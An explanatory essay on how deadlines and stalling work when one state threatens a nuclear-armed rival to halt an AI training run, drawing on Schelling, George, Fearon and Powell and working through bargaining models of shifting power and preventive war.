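# Deadlines, stalling and expected shifts in an AI lead during coercive bargaining

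## What deadlines and stalling mean when the stronger side's lead can change

In coercive bargaining, one state threatens another to get something from it, and the two argue over the terms, the timing and whether the threat is real. Research on it developed around nuclear weapons, bombing campaigns and blockades. A state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) might threaten a rival to protect or exploit its lead, but that lead could shrink or grow considerably during the talks. The value of a deadline, or of a request for more time, depends on whether the lead is growing or shrinking.

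Suppose one state (the leader) has the best AI, and a nuclear-armed rival (the target) is some months behind. The leader gives the target 60 days to shut down a large AI training run, the long computation that produces a new model, and threatens to disable the data centres if it refuses. Ten days later the target replies that the demand raises complicated questions and that it needs time to study them.

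The target could concede by shutting the project down and letting the leader check that it has. It could escalate by refusing openly and putting its nuclear forces on alert, or by striking at something the leader values. Or it could stall, as its reply suggests, which means delaying a clear answer to the demand in the hope that its position improves. It could do this through talks, silence or partial compliance, such as closing one site while moving the work to another.

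On day 60 the leader must choose whether to carry out its threat against a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, extend the deadline, or drop the demand. Alexander George, a political scientist who wrote about coercive diplomacy in 1994, warned leaders of powerful states that a weaker opponent with enough at stake may call their bluff, forcing them to back off or escalate. An extension postpones that choice. George also noted that a coercing state may reduce or increase the sense of urgency as a crisis goes on. The target knows this too, so the 60-day deadline is open to negotiation.

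### Why a demand for action needs a date

In "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, and most later work on threats starts from that distinction. Deterrence uses a threat to keep another state from acting, while compellence, a word Schelling coined, uses one to make a state do something or undo something it has done.

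He explained the difference with cars. A driver who parks across the road can sit there and leave it to the next driver whether to collide. A driver who wants a parked car out of his way has a harder job. Threatening to ram it achieves little while he can still brake, so he has to build up so much speed that only the parked driver can prevent the crash.

A threat like "Cross this line and we shoot" needs no deadline, because it applies whenever someone crosses the line and succeeds for as long as nobody does. A demand for action does need one, because otherwise the target can go on considering it forever without ever defying anyone. As Schelling wrote, "There has to be a deadline, otherwise tomorrow never comes."

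A deadline can also fail because it gives the target too little time to comply, or so much that it need not comply. Schelling's example was that it would be useless to threaten to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians were out by next month. Whether 60 days is reasonable in the invented case depends on what "stop" covers. Operators could halt a computation within hours, but proving to foreign inspectors that nobody has restarted it elsewhere might well take longer than two months, in which case the target would really need the extra time it asked for.

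Schelling argued that a threat meant to end something the opponent is already doing has much of the character of compellence, because the opponent has to change its behaviour, which again raises the question "by when?" This applies to the 60-day threat, even though "stop" may sound like a demand for inaction, which would make the threat deterrence. He thought such demands were easier to specify for a discrete activity like U-2 spy flights than for support to insurgents, which outsiders struggle to define, observe or attribute. An AI training project probably more closely resembles support to insurgents, because the target could split it up, rename it or describe it as ordinary commercial computing.

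Schelling argued that when compliance means sustained good behaviour, the coercing side needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that it can repeat. The target, in turn, needs an assurance that giving way will end the pressure. In Schelling's version, the coercing side promises roughly that if the target moves back a mile, it won't shoot and won't then try for a second mile. He thought such promises were hard to demonstrate in advance without a long record of keeping one's word. They are even harder to believe when the side making them expects to be much stronger next year, which is one form of what political scientists call the commitment problem.

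Todd Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, rejected the idea that compellence must have a deadline. He collected 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened force to get it. He reported that few of the threats named a date, because leaders like to keep their options open in a crisis, although some implied one. He left deadlines out of his definition and treated the claim that firm deadlines make threats work better as a hypothesis to test.

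Sechser is right about the definition, and his point weakens Schelling's rule as a description of what states do. But much of Schelling's reasoning still holds, because it requires only that waiting harm the target, and a deadline is one way to arrange that. George listed others. Alerts and troop movements can convey that time is short without a stated deadline, and in what he called the "gradual turning of the screw" the coercing state raises the pressure step by step with no time limit. Schelling described blockade in similar terms, as a pressure that does little on the first day but adds up afterwards. If the leader in the example cut off the target's supply of advanced chips until the project stopped, it would not need a sixty-day deadline.

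The 60-day demand is compellence partly because the project is already running. If the leader had made the same demand a month before the start, it would look like deterrence. Sechser did not count China's 1950 warning to the United States not to enter North Korea as compellence, because American forces had not yet crossed the 38th parallel, even though Washington had already approved the move. He also recounted a dispute over American threats against China in the 1950s. Washington saw them as protecting Taiwan, but Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein argued that Beijing saw an attempt to force it to accept the division of its country. The two sides in an AI dispute could likewise disagree about what the status quo is. The leader might think it is defending its present lead, while the target might see its own steady progress as normal and a pause as a loss.

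### What stalling looks like

Stalling can appeal to a government for reasons that have little to do with any lead. In *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military practitioners, Tami Davis Biddle stressed that everyone can see when compellence succeeds, because the target has to perform an act, and that the act usually involves some humiliation. A deterred state can say it never meant to attack, but Schelling observed that the Soviet Union could not claim it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. A government that says it is still studying a demand can put off submitting without starting a war.

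North Korea, the weaker party, stalled in this way during the nuclear talks of the 2000s. *North Korea's Entrapment and Time Delay Tactics during Nuclear Negotiations* (Zhou and van Wyk, 2021) describes five tactics: slowing the talks, avoiding a final agreement, diverting attention to side issues, dragging things out until something changes at home or abroad, and wearing the opponents down. The main side issue was US sanctions on Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau. North Korea suspended the talks over the sanctions, came back, and walked out again in March 2007 because the funds frozen at the bank had not arrived. It tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009 and kept its programme.

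It is harder to say how much of the delay was deliberate. The sanctions were a real grievance, and Zhou and van Wyk allow that some of the delay may have come from the difficulty of the negotiations. They also chose the two rounds they studied because delay had featured in them, so the case can show how stalling works but is weak evidence of how often it works. They take from earlier research on negotiation the condition that delay is effective only when the other side has no good alternative to an agreement, and this seems likely to apply to AI too. A leader that could disable the data centres with little effort or risk would have such an alternative.

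Honest study and stalling look alike to the leader. In *Words of War* (2025), the political scientist Eric Min separates sincere negotiations, in which the parties want an agreement, from insincere ones, in which at least one party uses the talks for some other purpose. He quotes Margaret Thatcher, who refused to talk with Argentina during the Falklands War because she expected the talks to drag on while the military option became harder to use. Ukraine's government turned down Russian proposals for talks in October 2022 because it feared that Moscow wanted time to conscript and resupply. Min's evidence comes from wars already under way. In a peacetime standoff over a training project, the leader would not be losing soldiers as it waited, so it might be slower to call the talks a trick.

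### Which side time favours

An AI lead is how far one state's AI is ahead of another's. Analysts express it either as a time lag ("six months behind") or as a ratio of capability, and one can change while the other stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that some measure of capability doubles every twelve months. A state six months behind then has about 70% of the leader's capability. If progress speeds up until the measure doubles every four months, the same six-month lag leaves it with about 35%. Its government could truthfully report that it was no further behind in time, even though its capability relative to the leader had halved.

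How a target responds to a deadline depends partly on whether it expects the stronger side's lead to grow or shrink. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, describes two views of what happens to a lead in AI that matches human abilities across the board. In one, rivals imitate and invest, and the early lead shrinks as leads in earlier technologies did. In the other, the lead grows because better AI is used more widely, which brings experience and income that go into more hardware and better AI. Sytsma modelled two competing economies with gaps in the quality of technology, its deployment and hardware, and ran the model across thousands of combinations of assumptions. Both outcomes appeared robustly. The model assumes, among other things, that AI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it, and it concerns economic weight, so it cannot be used to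 determine which outcome a government faces or how a military crisis would go.

If the target expects to catch up, it gains by waiting, because each month of talks leaves the leader with less to threaten with. A target that can avoid punishment in the meantime will therefore want long talks, while the leader will want a short deadline and will be reluctant to extend it. Unlike a disputed island, the training project is how the target means to catch up, so conceding would mean giving up what made waiting attractive. George argued that an opponent's resistance rises with the size of the demand, and this is a very large demand for a state that believes it is closing the gap.

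If the target expects to fall further behind, an extension does the leader little harm, since the leader will be stronger on day 120 than on day 60. The target might concede early, while the leader would still offer something for its cooperation, or escalate while it still has some hope of success. Sytsma's economic model has a similar result: a follower that acts while the gap is small gets far more from its effort than one that waits, though his followers were changing economic policy, not going to war. A target that expects to lose ground may also stall in the hope that an election in the leader's country or a crisis elsewhere will help it. Stalling by itself is therefore weak evidence that a government thinks it is catching up.

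The two governments may disagree about which way the lead is moving. If each believes it is moving in its own favor, both can be patient, and the deadline may slip more than once. The situation is more dangerous when each believes it is losing ground, because both then have a reason to hurry. Which side benefits from stalling, and for how long, also depends on how likely the leader is to act and what is lost by waiting. Bargaining theorists have worked this out formally.

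### Nuclear forces and the far end of a growing lead

In the 60-day example the target has nuclear weapons, and much depends on whether they would survive an attack. In a secure second-strike force, enough weapons would survive to retaliate with unacceptable damage. While the target has such a force, the leader cannot disarm it, and even a limited strike on data centres carries some risk of nuclear war. That risk makes the leader's threat less credible from the first day. Schelling pointed out that threatening to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves does not work well, because nobody believes the threat until the bomb is thrown, and by then the damage is done.

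A state has a decisive strategic advantage when such restraints no longer hold and it is strong enough to lastingly impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes his definition, which describes advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case for expecting a state to gain such an advantage. The argument is that once AI systems do most AI research, any gap between the first state and the rest can only grow. The leading state could then develop cyberweapons that disable a rival's retaliatory forces, or defences that stop its missiles, and use its position to shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force.

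The 60-day demand is a small early version of that last step. Amadori and colleagues report that step as a prediction some experts make. A second group expects humanity to lose control of such systems, and a third expects AI to replace much human work without upsetting the balance between states. If a target thinks there is a fair chance that the first group is right, waiting carries a risk that no ordinary arms race has posed, since the target might suddenly lose its deterrent.

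### Evidence from neighbouring cases

No nuclear power is known to have used an AI lead to coerce another, so all the evidence about how a target would respond is indirect. Bargaining models show what rational states would do when power is shifting or a deadline is near, though George doubted that leaders under pressure calculate so carefully. Statistics of past threats show how often targets gave way, but Sechser's cases stop in 2001 and none involves AI. In some historical crises, a government believed that time was against it, usually because of a rival's army or weapons programme. Experimenters have put people, and more recently language models, under deadlines, but with stakes far lower than those of a nuclear crisis. Researchers also measure the gap between American and Chinese AI, but their measurements may not match what either government believes. Only the published analyses of US–China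 AI competition address the question directly, and the events they discuss have not happened.

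## Bargaining models: when an expected change in power leads to war

Governments know that war destroys lives, money and equipment. If two governments could roughly foresee how a war would end, they could agree to that outcome in advance and avoid these losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to do so, and much of the later work on shifting power builds on his answer.

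Fearon illustrated the puzzle with $100. Two players can agree on how to split the money, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon proved that such a range of deals exists whenever fighting is costly, the parties can divide what they are arguing about, and neither likes to gamble for its own sake.

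A difference in strength therefore doesn't explain a war. If one player has a 90% chance of winning, it expects to gain $70 from a fight, and the other expects to lose $10. The stronger player can insist on at least $70, and the weaker player will agree. By the same reasoning, a large but steady AI lead should change the terms of a settlement without making war more likely.

One possible explanation for war is that some things can't be split, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. A training run looks similar, since it either goes ahead or stops. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because governments can add money or other issues to a deal. Robert Powell went further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that two states could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the destruction. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize, so the real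 obstacle is that neither side can commit to honoring the result.

### Hidden strength and hidden resolve

Fearon thought two explanations for war survived scrutiny, and the simpler one is that each government knows things the other doesn't. If both players in the $100 game are certain they would win, each values a fight at $80 and no split satisfies both. Sharing information would help, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can take the other at its word. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought Japan's army was weak. Fearon argued that Japan couldn't correct them, because Russia had no reason to trust Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. A country leading in AI might have the same trouble proving the strength of a cyberweapon, since demonstrating it would show the target what to repair.

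Uncertainty about the other side's willingness to fight has a similar effect. Suppose that in the $100 game a fight costs player A $10, and A knows only that it costs player B between nothing and $40, with every amount equally likely. A does best by demanding $65. B refuses if its cost is below $15, so A accepts a 37.5% chance of a fight in return for better terms. Fearon proved for a game of this type that letting B announce its costs beforehand generally leaves the demand and the risk unchanged, because B would claim low costs whatever its true costs were. A leader that sets a 60-day deadline without knowing how much the target would risk takes the same kind of gamble.

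Powell argued that hidden information explains some wars poorly. Britain was unsure in 1938 how much Hitler wanted. By August 1939 it was much surer and more ready to fight. When war comes as uncertainty falls, something else must be preventing a deal.

### Why a declining state might fight now

Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it. Preventive war is the main example.

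Suppose two states bargain over how to divide a prize worth 1 in each of infinitely many rounds. They discount later rounds by a factor d per round, so at d = 0.9 the whole stream of prizes is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In any round, either state can fight instead, and the winner takes the whole prize in that round and every later one. The declining state wins with probability p1 if it fights today and p2 if it fights later. War costs it c, in the same units as the prize, so fighting today is worth p1/(1 − d) − c to it.

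If the declining state waits, the most the rising state can give it today is the entire prize, worth 1. From the next round on, the rising state is stronger and need only offer enough to prevent a war. That amount is what the declining state could then get by fighting, p2/(1 − d) − c, or zero if fighting would be worth less than nothing, since a state can always let the prize go. The declining state fights today if

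p1/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d · max[0, p2/(1 − d) − c].

This condition assumes that the rising state concedes everything today and only the minimum tomorrow. If even conceding everything today is too little to prevent war, no offer will. The second assumption reflects the commitment problem, since the rising state cannot bind itself to concede more later. Fearon stated the condition in terms of the rising state's odds of winning, but the two versions are equivalent as long as fighting later would still be worth something to the declining state.

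If p1 = 0.6, d = 0.9 and c = 3, fighting today is worth 6 − 3 = 3 to the declining state. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.5 tomorrow, a war then will be worth 2, and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it fights today. If its chance will fall only to 0.55, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, and the two states can avoid war.

Even in the case that ends in war, there are deals that both states would prefer. A fixed 35% of the prize in every round is worth 3.5 to the declining state, more than the 3 it expects from fighting. The rising state would keep 65%, worth 6.5, whereas a war today would bring it only 1 if it also pays a cost of 3. But by the next round the declining state would accept 20% rather than fight, so the rising state would offer only 20%. The declining state cannot commit either, as Fearon pointed out. If it could bind itself to fight tomorrow over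 any cut, the rising state would have no reason to make one, but when tomorrow comes the declining state will prefer a smaller share to a war.

Fearon stressed that the declining state in this model fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects its rival to attack. Both governments agree about who is stronger and what each wants, so more accurate measurements of an AI lead would not remove the problem. They could make it worse if they convinced a government that it was about to fall far behind.

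### Speed matters as well as size

In the example, a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 causes a war if it happens in one round but not if it happens in two equal steps. The table gives the smallest share of the prize that keeps the declining state from fighting in each round.

| Declining state's chance of winning | Share needed today | Next round | Every round after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
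| Falls to 0.55 and stays there | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Falls to 0.55, then to 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Falls straight to 0.5 | 1.20 | none possible | none possible |

The declining state loses something at each step of the slower decline, and the rising state can compensate it out of that round's prize. The sudden decline would require compensation of 1.2 at once, but only 1 is available. Powell gave a general condition that also applies to coups and civil wars. War follows when the shift in power within one round is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side receives what it could get by fighting.

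In a note to a later paper on bargaining, Fearon counted both the time it takes to answer an offer and the time a state needs to turn its latest gains into military strength as part of the length of a bargaining round. For AI, the time needed to convert gains could be the months between training a better model and putting it to military use. Meeting weekly instead of monthly would then do little to slow the shift in power, though it might help the governments agree on compensation sooner.

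Whether the declining state fights also depends on who sets the terms after power shifts. If the declining state could still dictate them in the example, and war would cost the rising state 3 as well, the declining state could keep 80% of the prize even after its chance of winning had fallen to 0.5. Waiting would be worth up to 8.2, so it wouldn't fight. Powell therefore described bargaining power as a cushion against decline. In his version of the model, war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, the states are very patient and the declining state makes the offers. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the declining state fights only if its chance of winning drops by more than 25 percentage points in one round. If war destroys half, no drop is large enough to make it fight.

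Powell applied the same reasoning to surprise attack. A state that keeps talking gives its rival a chance to strike first, which shifts the odds even if neither side's underlying strength is changing. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, and striking first instead of second raises a state's probability of winning by more than 25 percentage points, patient states can't keep any agreement. A leader planning to disable data centres by cyberattack would have a reason to act before the target secured them, and the target might expect this.

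### The cost of war and the fear of destruction

The results so far depend on a fairly low cost of war. At c = 5, fighting today is worth 6 − 5 = 1 in the example, the same as one peaceful round with the entire prize. No expected decline then justifies war, even if the declining state will have no chance of winning tomorrow.

The damage from a nuclear war would far exceed the value of holding almost any prize for five rounds. Each side would then in principle give up the whole prize to avoid fighting. Every possible division of the prize lies inside the bargaining range, so the model can't predict which government will give way. The outcome would depend on how much risk each government believed the other would run.

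This changes if a state fears something worse than losing the prize. The zero in the formula is the payoff to a government that gives up everything in dispute but survives. If falling behind would instead expose it to a loss of L that it could neither fight off nor escape by submitting, waiting would be worth at most 1 − 0.9L. At c = 5, any such loss is enough to make war preferable. At c = 50, which is closer to a nuclear exchange, fighting today is worth −44, so L has to exceed 50, meaning the state must fear something worse than the war itself. If it thought the loss only 10% likely and otherwise expected to lose only the prize, L would have to exceed 500.

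A government might see a case for preventive war if it expected a rival with superintelligence to disarm and then destroy it, but it would not if it expected only to lose markets and influence. Between two states with secure second-strike forces, the case therefore depends heavily on how likely the government thinks a decisive strategic advantage is and what it thinks the winner would do with it.

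### Which government is losing ground

If the target is catching up, the leader is the declining state. The faster it expects to lose its advantage, the more believable its threat to attack the data centres becomes, provided its expected losses from attacking are small enough. In the model, the rising state avoids war by making its largest concessions immediately, whereas a target that stalls puts them off. Suppose the leader's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.55, and the target leaves it with only the 30% that would satisfy it if power were stable. Waiting is then worth 0.3 + 2.25 = 2.55 to the leader, less than the 3 it expects from war. A target that hopes to catch up would therefore be wise to offer something substantial early, such as a pause of several months or a limit on the size of its training runs, even though this would slow its progress.

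If the target is falling behind, it is the declining state in this model, and the leader should ask it for little today because it already expects to have to accept worse terms later. With stable power, the target would settle for 30% of the prize. If it expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 0.6 to 0.55, it needs 75% this round, and it would fight rather than accept half. The 60-day ultimatum takes something away from the target when the leader should be compensating it for its expected decline.

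The leader also can't credibly promise to stop at today's demand. Suppose it says that it wants only this one training run halted. Next year it might be able to insist that the target give up its advanced chips, and the year after that it might demand limits on the target's missile forces. Even if the leader was sincere at first, it could later find that a larger demand would succeed. Fearon similarly argued that, whatever Russia's intentions before 1914, growing stronger would have drawn it into a bolder policy in the Balkans, because Austria would have had to tolerate it. He doubted that fear of Russian growth caused the war by itself, but thought it made Berlin much more willing to risk war.

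### When the concession itself shifts power

The shifts in power discussed so far happen on their own, as economies or technologies grow at different rates. But a state that gives up an AI programme also gives up part of its future strength. Fearon's 1995 article mentions Finland's refusal in 1939 to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they didn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

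*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, a draft paper by Fearon (1996), models two states bargaining over territory, where the amount each holds in one round determines its chance of winning a war in the next. As long as small transfers of territory cause only small changes in power, the weaker side doesn't fight at the start, even though each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. The demanding state takes just little enough territory that fighting over it isn't worthwhile, then does so again, which Schelling called salami tactics.

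In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and the conceding state gives up c(1 − d)² of the total each round, where c is its cost of war and d is the weight it puts on the future. It concedes more per round if war would cost it more, and less if it cares more about the future. With c = 3 and d = 0.9, it gives up 3% per round, so a state that starts with 60% of the territory loses everything in 20 rounds without a war.

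Whether the slicing stops depends on how strongly resources affect the odds in war. Fearon found that if a small gain in territory greatly improves a state's chance of winning, the weaker side is eventually eliminated or nearly so. If the effect is weak, the conceding state loses territory faster than it loses military strength, so it becomes more willing to fight for what remains. Suppose each percentage point of territory adds half a percentage point to a state's chance of winning, states with equal territory have even odds, and war costs the conceding state one round's prize. The slicing then ends when the demanding state holds 70% of the territory. If a modest advantage in AI translated into a large military advantage, there might be no such stopping point.

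War becomes possible in the model when a single concession causes a jump in power, as when the disputed land includes a mountain pass that the demanding state can't take in small enough pieces. Powell worked out how large the jump must be for war to be possible if war destroys a fixed share of the prize. When the side demanding concessions also dictates the terms, any jump can lead to war if the states are patient enough. When the conceding side dictates the terms, the jump has to be much larger, more than 25 points if war destroys a fifth of the prize.

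A demand to end an AI programme is more like the mountain pass, especially if the target believes that an intelligence explosion is close and that stopping now means never catching up. A limit on computing power that tightens by a few per cent each year is more like the salami. The model implies that the gradual limit is less likely to provoke a war but could strip the target of its programme over time. A target that understood this might refuse even a mild first demand if it could commit to refusing.

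According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on expansion under the threat of major war, step-by-step seizures appeal to policymakers when retaliation would be costly, reversal is unlikely, seizure is easy, the expanding state can undercut fears of future predation, and further gains are possible. The last two conditions conflict, because the state has to persuade its victim that it will stop while it still stands to gain by continuing. An AI leader would meet the first condition, since war with a nuclear-armed target would be extremely costly. It would have more trouble reassuring the target if everyone expected its lead to grow.

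### Objections to the model

The states in these models know exactly how power will shift, but nobody knows this about AI. Suppose the declining state in the example thinks its chance of winning may either fall from 0.6 to 0.5 or stay at 0.6. It fights only if it thinks the fall is more than about 78% likely. If the possible fall is to zero, a 26% chance is enough. A government could therefore go to war over a modest chance of disaster but not over a probable small decline.

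In this model, it is also dangerous for both governments to believe they are losing ground. Suppose each has an even chance of winning today, war would cost either of them 3, and each expects its own chance to fall to 0.45 and the other side to dictate terms from then on. Each needs 65% of today's prize to keep it from fighting, so together they need 130%. If they agreed on which of them was declining, only that state would need compensation, and the prize would be large enough to provide it. Exchanging accurate information could therefore prevent a war in this case, but not when both sides correctly expect a large shift.

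Thomas Chadefaux raised a different objection by asking why a rising state wouldn't slow down a shift in power that would cause a war. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that, in a model that otherwise predicts war, shifts in power no longer lead to it when states can bargain over the sources of their power as well as over the prize. In the worked example, the rising state gets a payoff of 1 from war, but 7 from peace if it spreads its gain over two rounds. Chadefaux's main historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets. The agreement involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Fearon had anticipated the idea in 1995, noting that great powers in earlier centuries sometimes let a rival take territory to make up for their own gains.

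Chadefaux listed several limits to his own argument. States can't hand over knowledge or experience, a first nuclear weapon changes power too abruptly for a finely adjusted concession, and a state may not give up economic growth to reassure its neighbours. He thought the problem with knowledge was less serious than it seems, because skill mostly multiplies material strength. This partly fits AI, because a state with clever algorithms still needs chips and electricity to train large models. But it can copy a finished model and run it on far less hardware than the training took, so a limit agreed after training would come too late. AI is also used across the economy, and a government might regard a cap on it as a cap on growth. The leader's 60-day demand is itself an attempt to bargain over power, but an unpromising one because it requires one side to make all the concessions. Whether milder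 limits would last depends partly on inspection and enforcement.

Another objection is that political leaders care less about the distant future than these states do. In a declining state, this favours peace. With p1 = 0.6 and c = 3, no decline leads to war if d is 0.85 or lower, because the gains from fighting come too late to matter. In a rising state, impatience makes war more likely. Chadefaux found that a rising state that cares little about the future won't make large concessions now for later gains, and a more patient rival may then attack. He suggested that the most dangerous pair would be an impatient rising democracy and a patient declining autocracy. That would describe a United States with a growing lead and a China that expected to fall behind. But he warned that nobody can observe discount factors directly, and that assigning them to types of government is risky.

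Leaders may also fight to stay in office. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction chooses between a settlement and a war that would improve its chance of keeping power. Suppose the faction has a 50% chance of keeping power after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory, and the state has a 60% chance of winning. Whoever governs must give the other faction a fifth of the country's income. The faction prefers war if fighting destroys a tenth of what is at stake, even though both states would do better with a deal. It settles if fighting destroys half. The prospect of heavy losses restrains these leaders too, provided that they would bear the losses themselves.

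Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, objected that in the models of Fearon and Powell rising states should keep the peace and wait, while some weak and rising states, such as Germany and Japan in the Second World War, have gone to war. Germany is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because Hitler didn't expect it to keep rising. Powell quotes him telling his commanders in 1937 that he meant to act by 1943–45 at the latest, when he expected Germany's relative strength to peak. Governments in these models act on the future they expect, and a target that is growing rapidly could expect its growth to end, for instance because it was about to lose access to advanced chips.

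Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a harder objection, that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one side destroys the other. In the worked example, the winner keeps the prize forever. A strike on data centres would probably give the leader only a year or two before the target rebuilt, perhaps underground and less willing to negotiate. The leader would then face the same decline again, having already borne the losses from one attack. A preventive strike on an AI programme is therefore worth less than the formula implies, unless the leader expects to use the extra time to gain an advantage that the target could never overcome.

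## Bargaining models: how deadlines work and when stalling pays

In the previous section's models, a state responds to each offer immediately, by accepting it or fighting. The target in the 60-day example instead asks for more time, and its training run continues until the leader acts. Whether stalling is a sound policy depends on what could happen while the target waits. A deadline changes that calculation, sometimes to the target's advantage.

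### What a date adds to a demand

In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George and Simons list three parts of a full ultimatum: a specific demand, a time limit and a threat of punishment. Governments often leave out the time limit. In the loosest version, which George called "try-and-see", the coercing state makes its demand, backs it with one threat or limited action, and waits to see whether that is enough before trying another.

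His example was American policy in Bosnia in early 1993. The Clinton administration demanded that the warring parties let aid through and accept a peace plan, hinted at air strikes and called for tougher sanctions. In April it got the UN Security Council to authorise enforcement of a no-fly zone. By early summer Western governments had not settled on a next step, and the Serbs and Croats looked likely to keep much of the land their forces had taken. An AI leader following this approach might ban some chip exports, repeat its demand and wait.

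A deadline takes away the target's option of never answering, as Schelling noted, and it also helps the leader distinguish a slow answer from a refusal. Suppose the leader thinks the target is equally likely to be studying the demand honestly or stalling. An honest government would reply after 20 days on average, with the same chance of finishing on any day, while a stalling one would never reply. After two weeks of silence, the leader should think it about 67% likely that the target is stalling, and after 60 days about 95%. But if an honest reply takes 90 days on average, because inspection is hard to arrange, 60 days of silence raises the figure only to 66%. The leader therefore learns little from a deadline that is too short for honest study.

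A public date also commits the leader, since everyone can see whether it acts. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), show why this can be an advantage. In his game, two states each choose whether to escalate. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both do, each loses 5, and if neither does, nothing changes. In the equilibrium Slantchev finds most reasonable, each escalates 20% of the time, so both escalate in 4% of crises, and each loses 0.2 on average. If one state can first make it impossible for itself to back down, the other gives way and the committed state gains 1.

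A deadline has this effect only if the leader can't withdraw it, and leaders usually can. Slantchev discusses stronger ways to commit, such as an automatic response, and warns that even a tiny chance of a false trigger then creates a risk of disaster. For example, a cyberattack programmed for day 60 might hit a target that had complied on day 59 if the inspectors' report arrived late. The target can also commit first, such as by handing the decision to generals who would never agree to stop the project. If both sides have bound themselves, neither can back down.

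### What a date can cost

George and Simons suggest that President Johnson may have avoided giving North Vietnam an ultimatum in early 1965 because he feared having his bluff called. He didn't want to order all-out air attacks, which might have brought China and the Soviet Union into the war, and a rejected ultimatum would have revealed his reluctance.

The opposite danger is that the target believes the threat and attacks first. In 1941 an American oil embargo worked as an unspoken ultimatum to Japan, whose leaders decided to go to war by early December unless Washington softened its demands. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, describes a government that can yield, strike first or let the deadline pass. In his example, yielding is the option it likes least. It waits if it thinks an attack is less than 50% likely, and otherwise strikes first. Making the threat more believable can therefore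 make this government attack, but it won't make it yield. A target might reason the same way if it expected that giving up its AI programme would leave it permanently at the leader's mercy.

A target can also accept part of the demand. Before the Gulf War, the UN gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. According to George and Simons, the date at first meant only that war could come at any time after it. It became more of a deadline as American officials began to fear that Saddam Hussein would announce a partial or conditional withdrawal, which would have weakened the pressure while letting him keep some of his gains. He did not announce one, perhaps because he found any acceptance humiliating.

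Ultimata succeed more often than these dangers might suggest. HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, reports that its research director Tim Sweijs studied 87 ultimata from 1920 to 2020 and found that nearly half brought compliance. In most of the cases that escalated, the coercing state still got what it had demanded. But governments presumably issue ultimata more often when they expect to win, so these results don't show that adding a deadline to a given demand helps. Escalation would also be more dangerous against an opponent with nuclear weapons, even if the coercing state eventually won.

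Of the seven American cases that George and Simons compare, four involved an open or unspoken ultimatum. In those four, Washington succeeded in Laos in 1961–62 and over Cuba in 1962, and failed with Japan and Iraq. In the three cases without an ultimatum, it failed in Vietnam and had ambiguous results in Libya and Nicaragua. George and Simons doubted that success requires an ultimatum, but conceded that they couldn't settle the question from these cases.

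### Stalling as a gamble

A small model shows when a target should stall if the demand has no deadline. Let V be what the target loses by conceding, and K what it loses if the leader carries out its threat. Each month of delay brings a chance h that the leader punishes the target, and a chance g that the demand lapses because the leader has lost its lead and no longer dares to press it. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured h or g for an AI dispute.

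If the target stalls for one month and then concedes, it expects to pay hK + (1 − h − g)V. This is less than V if hK is less than (h + g)V. The target faces the same choice a month later, so if stalling is worthwhile once, it remains worthwhile until something happens. The standoff then ends in punishment with probability h/(h + g), and stalling costs hK/(h + g) on average. It is better than conceding if

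K/V < 1 + g/h.

With g = 1/6 and h = 1/12, the demand is twice as likely to lapse as the leader is to punish the target. The target should stall unless punishment would be more than three times as bad for it as conceding. With g = 0, punishment is certain to come eventually, so the target stalls only if conceding would be worse than punishment, which means the threat was too weak from the start.

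| Situation | g per month | h per month | Target stalls if K/V is below | Average length | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead closing | 1/6 | 1/12 | 3 | 4 months | 33% |
| Lead closing, leader quicker to act | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2 | 3 months | 50% |
| Lead growing, no prospect of a lapse | 0 | 1/12 | 1 | 12 months | 100% |
| Lead growing, patient leader, small chance of a lapse | 1/50 | 1/100 | 3 | 33 months | 33% |

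The last row describes a target that is falling behind but hopes that an election or a crisis elsewhere will distract the leader. It has as much reason to stall as a target that is catching up quickly, because the incentive to stall depends on the ratio of g to h. Stalling can make sense even when a lapse is unlikely, as long as the leader is even less likely to act.

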